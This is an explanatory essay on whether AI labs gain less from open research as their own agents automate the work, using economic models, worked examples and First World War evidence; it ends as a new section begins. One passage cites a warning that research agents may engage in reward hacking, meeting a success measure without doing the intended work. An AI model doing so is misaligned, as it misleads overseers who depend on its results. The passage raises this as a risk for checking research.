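# Automated AI research and the value of open scientific communities

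## What open research gives an AI laboratory and how automation could change it

Open research in artificial intelligence means publishing findings, methods, code or trained models so that people outside an organisation can use and criticise them. For a long time, the large AI companies presented work at academic conferences, posted papers online, released software tools and drew on what universities and rival companies published. Frontier laboratories, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, now hand a growing part of their research to their own AI systems. If those systems come to do most of it, a laboratory may gain less from openness or need outsiders for different things.

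Suppose a laboratory runs thousands of AI agents, programs built on a language model that can carry out long tasks by writing code and operating other software. The agents propose changes to how the laboratory trains its models, run the experiments and check the results. They find a training method that reaches the same performance with a fifth less computing power, and the laboratory must decide whether to publish it. Ten years ago, its managers would have had four reasons to publish. Outsiders might improve the method, critics might find a flaw in it, the paper would help attract good researchers, and staff who took part in the field would be better at using what others discovered. But publishing would also have helped competitors. Now the laboratory's agents could do some of the improving, criticising and reading themselves, and a competitor's agents could turn the paper into working code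 sooner than a human team would have.

One claim that follows is that in-house agents are substitutes for outside researchers. The more research a laboratory's agents can do, the less it gains from outsiders and the weaker its case for publishing. The opposing claim is that the two are complements. If agents made code and experiments plentiful, outsiders would become more valuable for what the agents do badly, such as checking results independently or producing ideas that the laboratory's own models would not. Agents might substitute for outsiders in providing some benefits of openness but not others.

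### Kinds of openness

"Publishing the method" could mean several things. A paper explains the idea and how well it worked, and a skilled group can often rebuild the method from that, though code makes this much easier. Training data let outsiders check whether the method or the data produced the gain. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, let anyone with the hardware run and alter the model. Outsiders can learn little from them about how the laboratory made it, so a company can release an open-weight model and keep its training method secret. A laboratory can also publish only results, such as test scores, or publish very little and let selected outsiders inspect its work.

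In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. He pointed out that even the most open laboratory of the time did not put webcams in its meeting rooms.

Laboratories mix these kinds of release because each one helps different people and has different drawbacks. Test scores may reassure customers and give competitors almost no useful information, but competitors can learn a great deal from code for a better training method. Weights are useful to thousands of developers, but the laboratory cannot take them back once people have downloaded them, and it may lose customers who would have paid to use the model.

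In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study from the inside how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This project was such a mixture, with Anthropic open about access, partly open about results and closed about methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings relied on the redacted material.

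### Four benefits, and what agents might do to them

When a laboratory publishes a training method, outsiders may build on it. A university group may try it on a type of model that the laboratory never trained, and another company may find and publish a cheaper variant. The laboratory benefits from this work without paying for it. Economists call this kind of benefit a spillover, and here it returns to the laboratory that published first.

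Agents could do much of this work in house. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, day and night, as long as there is enough computing power. Outsiders may also be working on outdated models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that faster research could widen the gap between the models inside companies and those the public can use. The warning concerns outsiders' role in managing risks, but the gap would also affect ordinary research, because an outside group could spend months improving a method on a model the laboratory had already replaced.

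The best reason to think outsiders would still matter is that many copies of one model do not provide the variety of ideas that many independent researchers do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that when everyone uses the same or similar AI models, their ideas become more alike over time. A group with different training, hardware and problems to solve might try something that none of the laboratory's agents would. Narayanan suspects that it is too early to tell whether companies will suffer from this sameness. Outsiders could also converge on the same ideas, because they too use a handful of commercial models. The case for outsiders therefore depends on ecosystem breadth, meaning a large number and variety of independent groups pursuing different approaches, and automation could reduce that breadth both inside and outside the laboratory.

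Much of the value of peer criticism depends on who does it. A team that has worked on a method for months shares assumptions about it. An outsider who has no stake in the method, and who might build a reputation by finding a mistake, may notice that the team compared it with a badly tuned competing method or that the test questions had leaked into the training data.

Agents can already do part of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything to confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A laboratory could have agents rerun every internal result in this way before anyone outside saw it.

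But a successful rerun shows only that the code produces the reported numbers. The experiment may still have measured the wrong thing, and a checking agent built on the same model as the agent that designed the experiment may miss the same error. Automation could also increase how much checking a laboratory needs. Chan and colleagues point out that agents would produce more experiments each week, that their errors might be harder for people to spot, and that they may engage in reward hacking, where a system satisfies the measure of success without doing what its makers wanted. Outside validation is harder to replace than outside labour because a laboratory cannot check its own work independently. A laboratory can get some outside validation without publishing, by admitting auditors who agree to keep its secrets. However, a few auditors will check less than a whole field would, and they may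 have to leave their best evidence out of their report, as METR did.

Publishing also attracts talent. Many researchers prefer an employer who lets them publish, because papers and talks build a reputation they can take to their next job. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A laboratory that forbids publication has to offer something else, such as higher pay or more computing power.

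If agents do most of the research, a laboratory might need fewer researchers and care less about what attracts them, but each remaining researcher would matter more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck on what the company's agents can produce, and reports that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Judgement is difficult to assess in an interview, and a record of published research can provide evidence of it. However, the study also found that junior posts made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. If Bostrom was right about who cares most about publishing, laboratories are hiring relatively fewer of the people whom an open policy attracts best. Laboratories could therefore still need talent after automation but find publishing a less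 effective way to attract it.

Absorptive capacity, the last of the four, is an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere. A company that does no research may not recognise which new papers matter, or may fail to make their methods work. Doing original research builds this ability, and taking part in the open research community keeps it current. People who publish get questions about their work, hear which approaches failed and learn the small tricks that authors leave out of papers.

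An agent can read far more papers than any person, and it can rerun experiments when the code and data are available. It therefore seems to have absorptive capacity without belonging to a research community. But it lacks the unwritten knowledge that passes between people who know one another, which an outsider, human or artificial, may never hear. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to catch errors. Without that understanding, they would also be worse at judging whether an agent had understood somebody else's discovery.

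A laboratory whose agents read well can use more of what others publish, so it benefits more from their openness, but the agents give it no new reason to publish its own work. A single laboratory might do best to read everything others release without releasing anything itself. If every laboratory did this, they would all have much less to read.

### Who gains: the laboratory, its country and the field

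Publishing the training method can therefore be wrong for the laboratory but right for others. If a start-up in the same country copies the method, the laboratory has a stronger competitor, but the country gains a second efficient company, and the research field gains another group that understands the method and may extend it. If the copier is in a rival country, the laboratory loses about as much and the field gains just as much. The laboratory's own country, however, may also lose if its government regards a technical lead as a matter of security.

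Each party also wants different kinds of openness. A laboratory weighs what it gets back against what competitors take. A government may care much less about a paper on training methods than about how fast its companies' systems are improving. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, and they described the possibility of an enormous acceleration in secret. Giving inspectors access would let governments track progress without handing code to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some sensitive measures only with auditors or key government officials. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

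None of that helps a doctoral student who wants to build on the method. The research field needs papers, code and weights to be publicly available, and it benefits from a variety of research groups even when no single company would pay to maintain that variety. Automation could make the interests of laboratories and the field diverge further. If a laboratory stopped needing outsiders, it would have less reason to publish, and the field would no longer see the most advanced research just as more of it moved inside companies.

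### How much of the research is automated

The claim gets stronger as agents take over more of the work, so assessing it requires measuring how much they do. Research consists of several tasks that AI may take over at different times. Toner and colleagues cite a small study that divided AI research into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating and studying other people's work. The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. If automation happened in that order, outsiders' code would lose its value to a laboratory before their ideas did.

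Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, breaks the work down much further in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since adopted the scale and writes the levels as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do the whole task |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for a lookup, some brainstorming or polishing text, and people work as they did before |
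| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

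A hypothetical example shows the difference between AL3 and AL4. A researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data improves a small model. At AL3, she chooses which removal methods to compare and asks the AI to write the code for each. She reads the code, decides which training runs to start, has the AI plot the results, and draws the overall conclusion herself. At AL4, she asks the AI to find out whether removing duplicates helps. It picks the comparisons, writes the code, starts the runs, fixes the one that crashes, and drafts a report. She steps in once to say the test set is too small, then approves the conclusion.

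Nobody would need to ask an AL5 system to work on a problem. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes such a system as one that identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it. According to Anthropic's own measurements, which Mint reports, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and worked at AL5 in none of it.

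The levels describe individual tasks, which are only part of a laboratory's work. Narayanan expects that AI will be able to take over anything people understand well enough to specify, and that people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to write down. If so, a laboratory could reach AL5 on every listed task and still depend on human judgement about which tasks to set. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day human research, which a list of today's tasks would miss.

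Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. The value of openness is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same laboratory both publishing a method and keeping it secret. Past openings and closures of science show real effects, but they predate AI agents. Current figures are available from inside laboratories, though mostly from companies with an interest in how those figures look.

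## Economic models of the value of openness

For decades, economists assumed that any firm could use a published discovery for free. A company that did research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so companies would do too little of it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that a firm needs absorptive capacity, the ability to learn from outside research, which it builds largely by doing research itself. Their theory is a strong reason to regard inside and outside research as complements. Whether it applies to a laboratory staffed mostly by AI depends on whether agents also have to do research in order to learn from other people's.

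### Absorptive capacity

A firm in the model adds to its knowledge through its own research and through whatever it manages to use of everyone else's:

new knowledge = own research + γ × (θ × competitors' research + T)

Here θ is the fraction of competitors' research that leaks into the public domain, and T is public knowledge from outside the industry, such as the output of universities. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the leaked research and outside knowledge that it can use. In a made-up example, a firm does 10 units of research and has 100 units of public knowledge around it. It gains 30 units of new knowledge if γ is 0.2 and 50 if γ is 0.4.

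The model's new assumption was that γ, the share of outside knowledge a firm can use, rises with the firm's own research, though by less with each extra unit. Leaks therefore discourage research by letting competitors take more of what the firm finds, but also encourage it, because the firm must do research to use what competitors leak. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks can raise research spending overall. This is most likely where outside knowledge is hard to learn, and where competition is so dispersed that one competitor's progress does the firm little harm.

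The same reasoning shows when outside knowledge is a substitute for a firm's own research and when it is a complement. If a firm can use outside knowledge without doing its own research, more knowledge from universities replaces work the firm would have done. If it needs in-house research to use that knowledge, a larger supply also makes in-house research more worthwhile.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American firms. They combined research spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which managers of research laboratories rated how relevant various sciences were to their industry. They reasoned that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less closely aimed at a firm's needs, so firms that depend on it should do more research. Spending did rise with the relevance of the basic sciences, and it fell slightly with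 that of the applied ones. Computer science was an exception, an applied field whose relevance raised spending as a basic science's did, perhaps because it was moving so fast. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even did more research where more of it leaked out. The evidence is indirect, because nobody had measured how hard anything was to learn, but it fits the theory better than it fits the idea that knowledge spreads like a radio signal.

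The equations also cover the extreme case where knowledge is so easy to learn that a firm can use all of it without doing any research of its own. In that case γ is 1 for every firm, outside knowledge merely replaces in-house research, and leaks only discourage that research, as the older economists thought. A laboratory whose agents could turn any paper into working code would be close to this extreme, and could use the field's results without taking part in the field. Its competitors' agents could presumably make full use of anything it published too.

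AI research may be some way from that extreme. Cohen and Levinthal expected firms to need more in-house research to learn from others when a field moves quickly and each finding builds on earlier ones. Automation would speed up the field as well as the reading, so a laboratory might need more agents to keep up. Unwritten knowledge is also harder to absorb, especially for an agent that learns from documents.

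The model does not by itself make a case for publishing, a limitation that matters more here than it did for manufacturers in the 1970s. In the model, γ depends on doing research, whether or not the firm publishes any of it, and firms do not choose θ, which depends on things like patent policy. A secretive laboratory with a huge research programme would therefore have excellent absorptive capacity. A case for publishing requires the further assumption that taking part in the open research community raises γ above what in-house research achieves alone. That is plausible for people, who trade tips with those they know.

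A year later, Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, looked at what the capacity consists of inside a firm. They began with psychological research showing that people learn new material more easily when it connects with something they already know. For instance, students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A firm needs staff with related knowledge, but it also needs them to know different things, because nobody can predict where the next useful idea will come from. Staff who share the same background communicate easily, but they may become closed to ideas from elsewhere, which is known as the not-invented-here syndrome.

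Copies of a single AI model may all find the same papers interesting and dismiss the same ones, even though the model knows something about far more fields than any person. Members of a human research group disagree about what is worth reading. A laboratory using AI researchers might have to create such disagreement deliberately, by using several different models or by keeping in touch with outsiders.

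On other points, agents weaken the 1990 argument. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity by hiring, because newcomers take a long time to learn how the firm works. A laboratory can give its code and records of past experiments to every new copy of an agent on the first day. Agents might also reduce the risk of what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer be able to tell which new findings matter. The firm then sees no reason to start again, and starting again costs more the longer it waits. A laboratory might catch up by having agents read several years of papers and rerun their experiments in a few weeks, if outsiders had kept publishing them.

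### Why a firm would share, and what AI staff change

Bostrom gave several reasons why firms might keep doing research even if they shared all their findings: absorptive capacity, the originator's head start, other things the firm owns that the idea makes more valuable, and researchers' wish to show their skill. The last two can also lead a firm to choose openness. A software company might give away its programs to sell more consulting and technical support, and openness helps firms hire researchers who want to show their skill. Absorptive capacity and the head start mainly explain why a firm that had to share would still do some research.

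The head start exists because copying takes time and effort, and agents reduce both. Suppose a laboratory publishes a cheaper way to train models, and a competitor's engineers would have needed four months to reproduce it. Agents might do it in two weeks. But the competitor also needs chips to use the method, and may have to wait for its next big training run. If so, the originator's lead shrinks to the time competitors need to find computing power, and a laboratory can still profit from a short lead. Bostrom noted that knowing something before anyone else, even briefly, can be worth money, for example to someone trading on the news that a technology has become feasible.

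A firm can profit from an invention that others copy if it owns complementary assets, which are other assets that the invention makes more valuable. One of Bostrom's examples is a mining company that invents a way to reach previously inaccessible ore. It profits from its own ore even if every other mining company copies the technique. An AI laboratory's complementary assets are computing power, data and customers. Bostrom argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, unequal access to computation and data would be the main remaining difference between developers. The laboratory with the most chips therefore has the least to fear from sharing a method that makes chips more productive. AI agents also run on chips, so automating research should make chips more important. The argument is much weaker for a small laboratory whose main advantage is that it thought of the method first.

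AI agents have no careers, so only the remaining human researchers would want to show their skill. Bostrom also mentioned that openness lets managers compare in-house research with outside standards. That benefit could grow with automation, because a manager who can no longer read most of what the agents produce has more use for an outside opinion on a sample of it.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to separate the effects of automation that these arguments tend to combine. A laboratory does 1 unit of research effort in house, and the rest of the world does 9. The laboratory can use 30% of the outside effort (2.7 units) if it takes part in open science, but only 10% (0.9 units) if it closes.

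If inside and outside effort are perfect substitutes, the laboratory's total effort is their sum. An open laboratory has 1 unit of its own and 2.7 from outside, for a total of 3.7, while a closed one has 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Closing therefore reduces its total by 49%. If AI multiplies the laboratory's own effort by 10 and does nothing for anybody else, the totals become 12.7 and 10.9. Closing still loses the laboratory 1.8 units, but that is now a reduction of only 14%. If outsiders get the same multiplier, the totals are 37 and 19, and the reduction is 49% again.

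With complements, the laboratory needs both kinds of effort and cannot replace one with the other. A simple formula for this is

output = 1 / (1/inside + 1/outside)

where "outside" means the outside effort that the laboratory can use. One way to picture it is a project that has to pass through two stages, one done in house and one that draws on outsiders. The formula adds up the time spent in each stage, so speeding up one stage soon stops helping because projects still have to get through the other. Before AI, closing cuts output from 0.73 to 0.47, a loss of 35%. When in-house effort grows tenfold, closing cuts it from 2.13 to 0.83, a loss of 61%.

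| Case | In-house effort | Outside effort | Output if open | Output if closed | Lost by closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, no AI | 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 49% |
| Substitutes, AI in the laboratory only | 10 | 9 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 14% |
| Substitutes, AI everywhere | 10 | 90 | 37 | 19 | 49% |
| Complements, no AI | 1 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 35% |
| Complements, AI in the laboratory only | 10 | 9 | 2.13 | 0.83 | 61% |
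| Complements, AI everywhere | 10 | 90 | 7.30 | 4.74 | 35% |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same formula to a different bottleneck. They consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI helps to improve. As that part becomes very efficient, improving it further barely improves the whole process, and a burst of rapid progress stalls. Both parts are inside the laboratory, whereas in the example above the part that doesn't improve is the outside world, and a laboratory that closes tightens its own bottleneck. Its output cannot exceed 0.9 if it is closed or 2.7 if it is open, however many agents it adds.

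A laboratory's row in the table depends partly on whether outsiders have comparable AI and enough computing power to use it. If they do, automation does not change the relative value of openness. The row also depends on whether outsiders' ideas differ in kind from those the laboratory's agents produce. A laboratory with far better AI loses little by doing without outsiders who only supply more of the same, but better agents make outsiders more valuable if they supply something the agents cannot.

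*Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) describes a theory in which academics choose their own topics while firms tell researchers what to work on. Academics accept lower pay for this freedom, which makes universities a cheap place for the early stages of research, though some academics choose work with no commercial use. Openness makes this less wasteful because other people can continue research that its originator has dropped, so more lines of research survive. AI agents do not ask for higher pay when told what to work on, which removes part of the universities' cost advantage. But a laboratory still has to decide which projects get its computing power, and it will usually favour those that look likely to improve its next model.

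The example holds the shares at 30% and 10%, but automation could change those too. If good agents let a closed laboratory use 25% of outside effort instead of 10%, the loss from closing in the complements case falls from 61% to 14% when only the laboratory uses AI. A laboratory can therefore depend heavily on outsiders' ideas and still have little reason to publish, as long as it can read them without sharing its own.

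### The cost of disclosure

So far the example leaves out what a laboratory loses when its competitors read its papers. Suppose an open laboratory loses a fifth of the value of its output this way. It should then close whenever closing would reduce its output by less than 20%. In the table, this happens in only one row, where inside and outside effort are substitutes and only the laboratory has AI. Being open still adds 1.8 units to the laboratory's output, as it did before AI, but the laboratory now loses about 2.5 units to competitors, a fifth of its output of 12.7. Automation can therefore make a laboratory close even when outsiders are as useful to it as before.

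The estimate of a fifth is a guess, and automation could make the true figure higher or lower. A laboratory that publishes an idea gives up the time it would otherwise have had the idea to itself. Suppose competitors would take 12 months to discover a training method on their own and 4 months to copy it from a paper. The laboratory then gives up 8 months of advantage by publishing. If agents cut the copying time to 1 month but don't speed up discovery, it gives up 11 months. If they also cut discovery to 3 months, it gives up only 2. But a month of advantage matters more when research moves faster. If copying, discovery and progress in general all become four times as fast, the 2 months the laboratory gives up contain as much progress as the 8 months did before, so it loses just as much by publishing.

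Automation seems likely to speed up copying more than discovery. An agent can learn from a paper that a method works and roughly how. Without the paper it has to search, and testing each possibility takes computing power. The difference should be smallest for ideas that are in some sense obvious. If competing laboratories use similar models, their agents may well try the same things in much the same order, so a laboratory would gain little by keeping such ideas secret. Secrecy would protect strange ideas for longer. A laboratory might then do best to publish its routine improvements and hide its most original work, which the open research community would most like to see.

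How much a laboratory loses by releasing its work also depends on how easily a competitor can use it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an established developer facing a new entrant. When the entrant's model is less compatible with the resources the developer has made public, the entrant gains less from them, and the developer can be more open without losing its position. Differences between companies' systems have probably protected many published methods in this way, because adapting somebody else's code to one's own system is tedious. Agents are good at this kind of work, so the protection may not last.

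Some of the harm from disclosure falls on people outside the laboratory. Bostrom argued that openness would tighten the race to build very advanced AI, because giving everyone the same algorithms would put more developers near the front and narrow the gaps between them. In his example, making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still be first, but in a tight race it might lose the lead to a less careful developer. More competitors would make it more likely that at least one skipped the work. A close race would also put developers at a disadvantage if their safety measures made a system slower or less capable.

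Automated research would probably make this worse, since a six-month delay matters more when everyone is moving faster. But the argument applies only to some kinds of openness. Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also thought outsiders might be especially useful for safety, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about how capable it is. He also considered a laboratory that starts open and closes later. Anything it published early would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous, so it could get the benefits of openness and avoid the worst of the harm. But nobody could then rely on its openness as a promise to share advanced AI.

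### Reading without publishing

If the laboratory in the example closes, it loses access to two-thirds of the outside work it used to draw on. The prospect of this loss gives it a reason to stay open, and also discourages free-riding, where a laboratory uses what others publish and contributes nothing. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that some firms do basic research largely so that they can respond quickly when a competitor makes a breakthrough, as a "fast second". Such a firm still has to do research, but a laboratory with agents that read very well might be a fast second with much less effort.

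The same model can describe a whole field if the 9 units of outside effort come from nine other laboratories of the same size and publishing still reduces output by a fifth. If all ten publish, each has 3.7 units before that reduction and about 3 after it. A laboratory that closed would avoid the reduction but have only 1.9 units, so it stays open. If agents let a closed laboratory use 25% of what the others publish, closing gives it 3.25 units, which is more than 3, so it closes. Every other laboratory has the same reason to close, however many of the rest are still publishing. Once all ten have closed, there is no published work to use, and each has only its own 1 unit, about a third of what it had when everyone published.

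Multiplying everyone's effort by 10 does not help, because all the totals grow together and their order stays the same. Openness was not completely secure before the agents arrived, either. With the original shares, a laboratory does better by publishing only if at least two others also publish. If a few laboratories stopped publishing, they would do no lasting damage, but if nearly all of them stopped at once, the rest would have no reason to continue.

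*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which firms choose how far to exclude others from their AI models. When knowledge spills over more strongly, every firm excludes others less, but firms still provide less openness overall than would be best for society. Competitors do sometimes exchange knowledge freely. In Bessen's model in *The Two Faces of Innovation*, inventors may do so when a new technology is not much better than the old one and the two coexist. A training method that cut costs by four-fifths would not meet that condition, so laboratories might go on sharing minor improvements long after they had stopped sharing important ones.

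The model of ten identical laboratories also leaves out everyone who publishes for other reasons. Universities depend less than companies on profiting from a monopoly, and academics build careers on papers. Academics would keep publishing after the companies stopped, so the pool of public research would shrink but not disappear. Its usefulness would depend on whether universities could afford the computing power to work on problems that frontier laboratories care about. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing might also pay for open research, because it increases demand for what they sell.

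A government or a group of laboratories could try to solve the problem by requiring everyone to publish. This would work in the example, since all ten laboratories prefer a world where everyone publishes to one where nobody does. But the example assumes that the amount of research is fixed. Bostrom thought that a single laboratory's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress, but he found the effect of a general rule ambiguous. If no laboratory could profit from keeping a discovery to itself, some might spend less on making discoveries. A rule that bound laboratories in only one country would also let those elsewhere read the published work without publishing their own.

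### Whether research will concentrate in a few firms

Some of the arguments above suggest that a few laboratories could end up doing most of the important research. Bostrom gave a reason to expect this if development is closed. When every developer has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, a group twice as large as another has more than twice the chance of finishing first. When discoveries are public and the winner only has to add the last one, a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. Closed development therefore favours large groups, and once they stop sharing their discoveries, small groups can no longer make up for their size by drawing on everyone else's work.

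A leader also has less to learn from those behind it. In Aghion and Jaravel's growth model, countries progress by innovating and by imitating the most advanced country. The gain from imitation is proportional to 1/a − 1, where a is a country's productivity as a fraction of the leader's. This expression equals 1 for a country at half the leader's productivity, about 0.11 for one at 90%, and zero for the leader. Imitation helps countries catch up only if they have enough skilled people to absorb what the leader knows. For countries that fall too far behind, investing in this absorptive capacity may no longer be worthwhile, so the gap becomes permanent. A university group that cannot run the AI models used in current research could be in a similar position.

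Automation could also make a lead self-reinforcing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms. They measure the loop's strength by how much faster discovery becomes when algorithms are 1% more efficient, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. If discovery speeds up by more than 1%, growth accelerates even without more researchers or computing power; otherwise, if it speeds up by less, growth slows.

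Their model does not include competing laboratories, but it can be applied to two closed laboratories with equal staff and computing power, one ahead of the other. If the loop is strong enough for growth to accelerate, the leader grows faster in percentage terms and extends its lead. If the loop is weaker, the laboratory behind grows faster and closes the gap. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is below this threshold but getting stronger. Even below it, a leader could still extend its lead, because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power.

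The best reply to the argument that leaders have little to learn is that knowledge differs in kind as well as in amount. A group with much weaker models may have worked for years on a different kind of architecture, or may understand a failure that the leader has never noticed. If outsiders' ideas do differ in kind, the leader needs them most when its agents have run out of its own ideas to try. The bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe also support this reply. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes many more. A laboratory could automate the easily checked work and then find that further progress depended on research it was no better at than anyone else.

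Secrets also leak, whatever a company's policy on publishing. When Bostrom wrote, ideas spread in large part through staff and interns moving between companies. Automation may reduce this, since a laboratory that replaces researchers with agents has fewer people who can take its ideas to a competitor. But laboratories also sell access to their models, and customers who use them for research get some of the benefit of the laboratory's progress without seeing how it was made. If outsiders can buy agents nearly as good as the laboratory's own, their situation is closer to the rows of the table where AI is everywhere. The laboratory's advantage then comes from its unreleased models and lasts until it releases them.

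A lack of computing power is harder to overcome. Bostrom judged in 2017 that computing power was fairly widely distributed, and that a small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to control most of the world's chips. He inferred that openness would shift influence towards those who could pay for hardware, including governments and established companies. If a few companies now own most of the chips suited to frontier research, openness would do less to keep research from concentrating than it once might have, because outsiders could read every method and still be unable to try them at the scale where they matter.

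## What earlier openings and closures of science did

The worked examples used invented figures for what a laboratory loses when it cuts itself off from outsiders. To get real figures, economists have used natural experiments, events that changed some people's access to research and left other people's much as it was. Comparing the two groups shows roughly what the change did. The two World Wars closed off research on a large scale, and licence agreements in the late 1990s opened some up. Studies of corporate research and job offers lacked such an event, but they measure things that matter just as much to a laboratory deciding whether to publish. All the researchers involved were human, so a finding applies to automated research only if its cause does too.

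### Losing access to foreign research

Before the First World War, the German journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) calculates these delays from the stamps librarians put on each issue. The war had split the leading scientific countries between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers until 1926. Conference organisers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919 and still excluded them from about half in 1925.

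Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Scientists seem not to have seen the new enemy papers, since citations to enemy papers from before the war showed no large dip. Spite may explain some of the drop, but if it were the main reason, citations to the older papers would probably have fallen sharply too.

To measure how losing access to enemy research after 1914 affected scientists' work, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied heavily on that research with fields that had not. In their main example, 32% of American biochemists' prewar citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy camp, most of it German, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output in top journals fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. Physicists in Italy had relied on enemy research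 more than almost anyone, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that took all its leading research from its home country. The full sample covers 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930.

"Leading research" here means the most cited 1% of papers in a field. When Iaria and colleagues widened the definition to the top 3%, the estimated effect of losing access shrank by more than half, and it was smaller still for the top 5%. Losing access also made breakthroughs rarer. In fields that depended on foreign research, a scientist's chance of publishing work worthy of a Nobel Prize nomination had been about one in a thousand each year. For a field as dependent as American biochemistry, the estimated drop was about as large, reducing the chance to almost zero.

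Iaria and colleagues checked several other ways the war could have disrupted research. Scientists who relied on foreign research did not die at a higher rate than others. Leaving out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, hardly changed the result, and a similar pattern appeared within the United States, where no battles took place. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also published less, but the fall was about half as large as among those who had relied on enemy research. The smaller fall could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two, at least in the main estimate. This makes it harder to blame hostility between the camps for all of the damage. But a smaller fall would also be expected if late journals were the cause, because British and French journals reached Harvard weeks late rather than more than a year late.

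The study measures what scientists gain from other people's openness, but little of what they gain from publishing their own work. It also cannot separate the effect of losing papers from the effect of losing personal contact. In the early 1920s, German journals reached Harvard with a delay of about 100 days, while most conferences still excluded Germans. The scientists who had depended on enemy research had not caught up by 1930, even though journals and conferences had both been back to normal for several years. Perhaps losing the conversations hurt them more than losing the papers, or perhaps a field that falls behind recovers slowly whatever the cause.

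AI agents that do research would also suffer from a loss of papers. An agent can combine and extend ideas from its training or reading, but not ideas that never leave another company. Iaria and colleagues point out that the main difficulty of access today is picking out the leading research from millions of papers. Agents should be good at this, so they might lose more than a biochemist in 1913 would have if published work disappeared. But agents can also search for a missing idea much faster than the biochemist could, and with enough computing power, a laboratory might rediscover in weeks what a competitor was hiding.

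Both camps lost access at the same time during the war, which resembles all the AI laboratories closing together. Because losing the top 1% of research caused so much of the damage, it would matter who produces the top 1% in AI. If most of it comes from a few frontier laboratories, they could hurt one another badly by closing, even if universities kept publishing thousands of papers a year.

The study also offers some evidence on whether outside ideas complement in-house ability or substitute for it. The output of scientists with above-median productivity fell by 5 to 15 times as much as that of the rest. This suggests that outside ideas complement ability, because able scientists should have lost the least if they could replace the missing ideas with their own. However, the declines are in absolute numbers of papers, and scientists who rarely publish have few papers to lose. The result therefore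 doesn't show that a laboratory with excellent agents needs outsiders more than a weaker laboratory does, but it also doesn't support the view that such a laboratory can do without them.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

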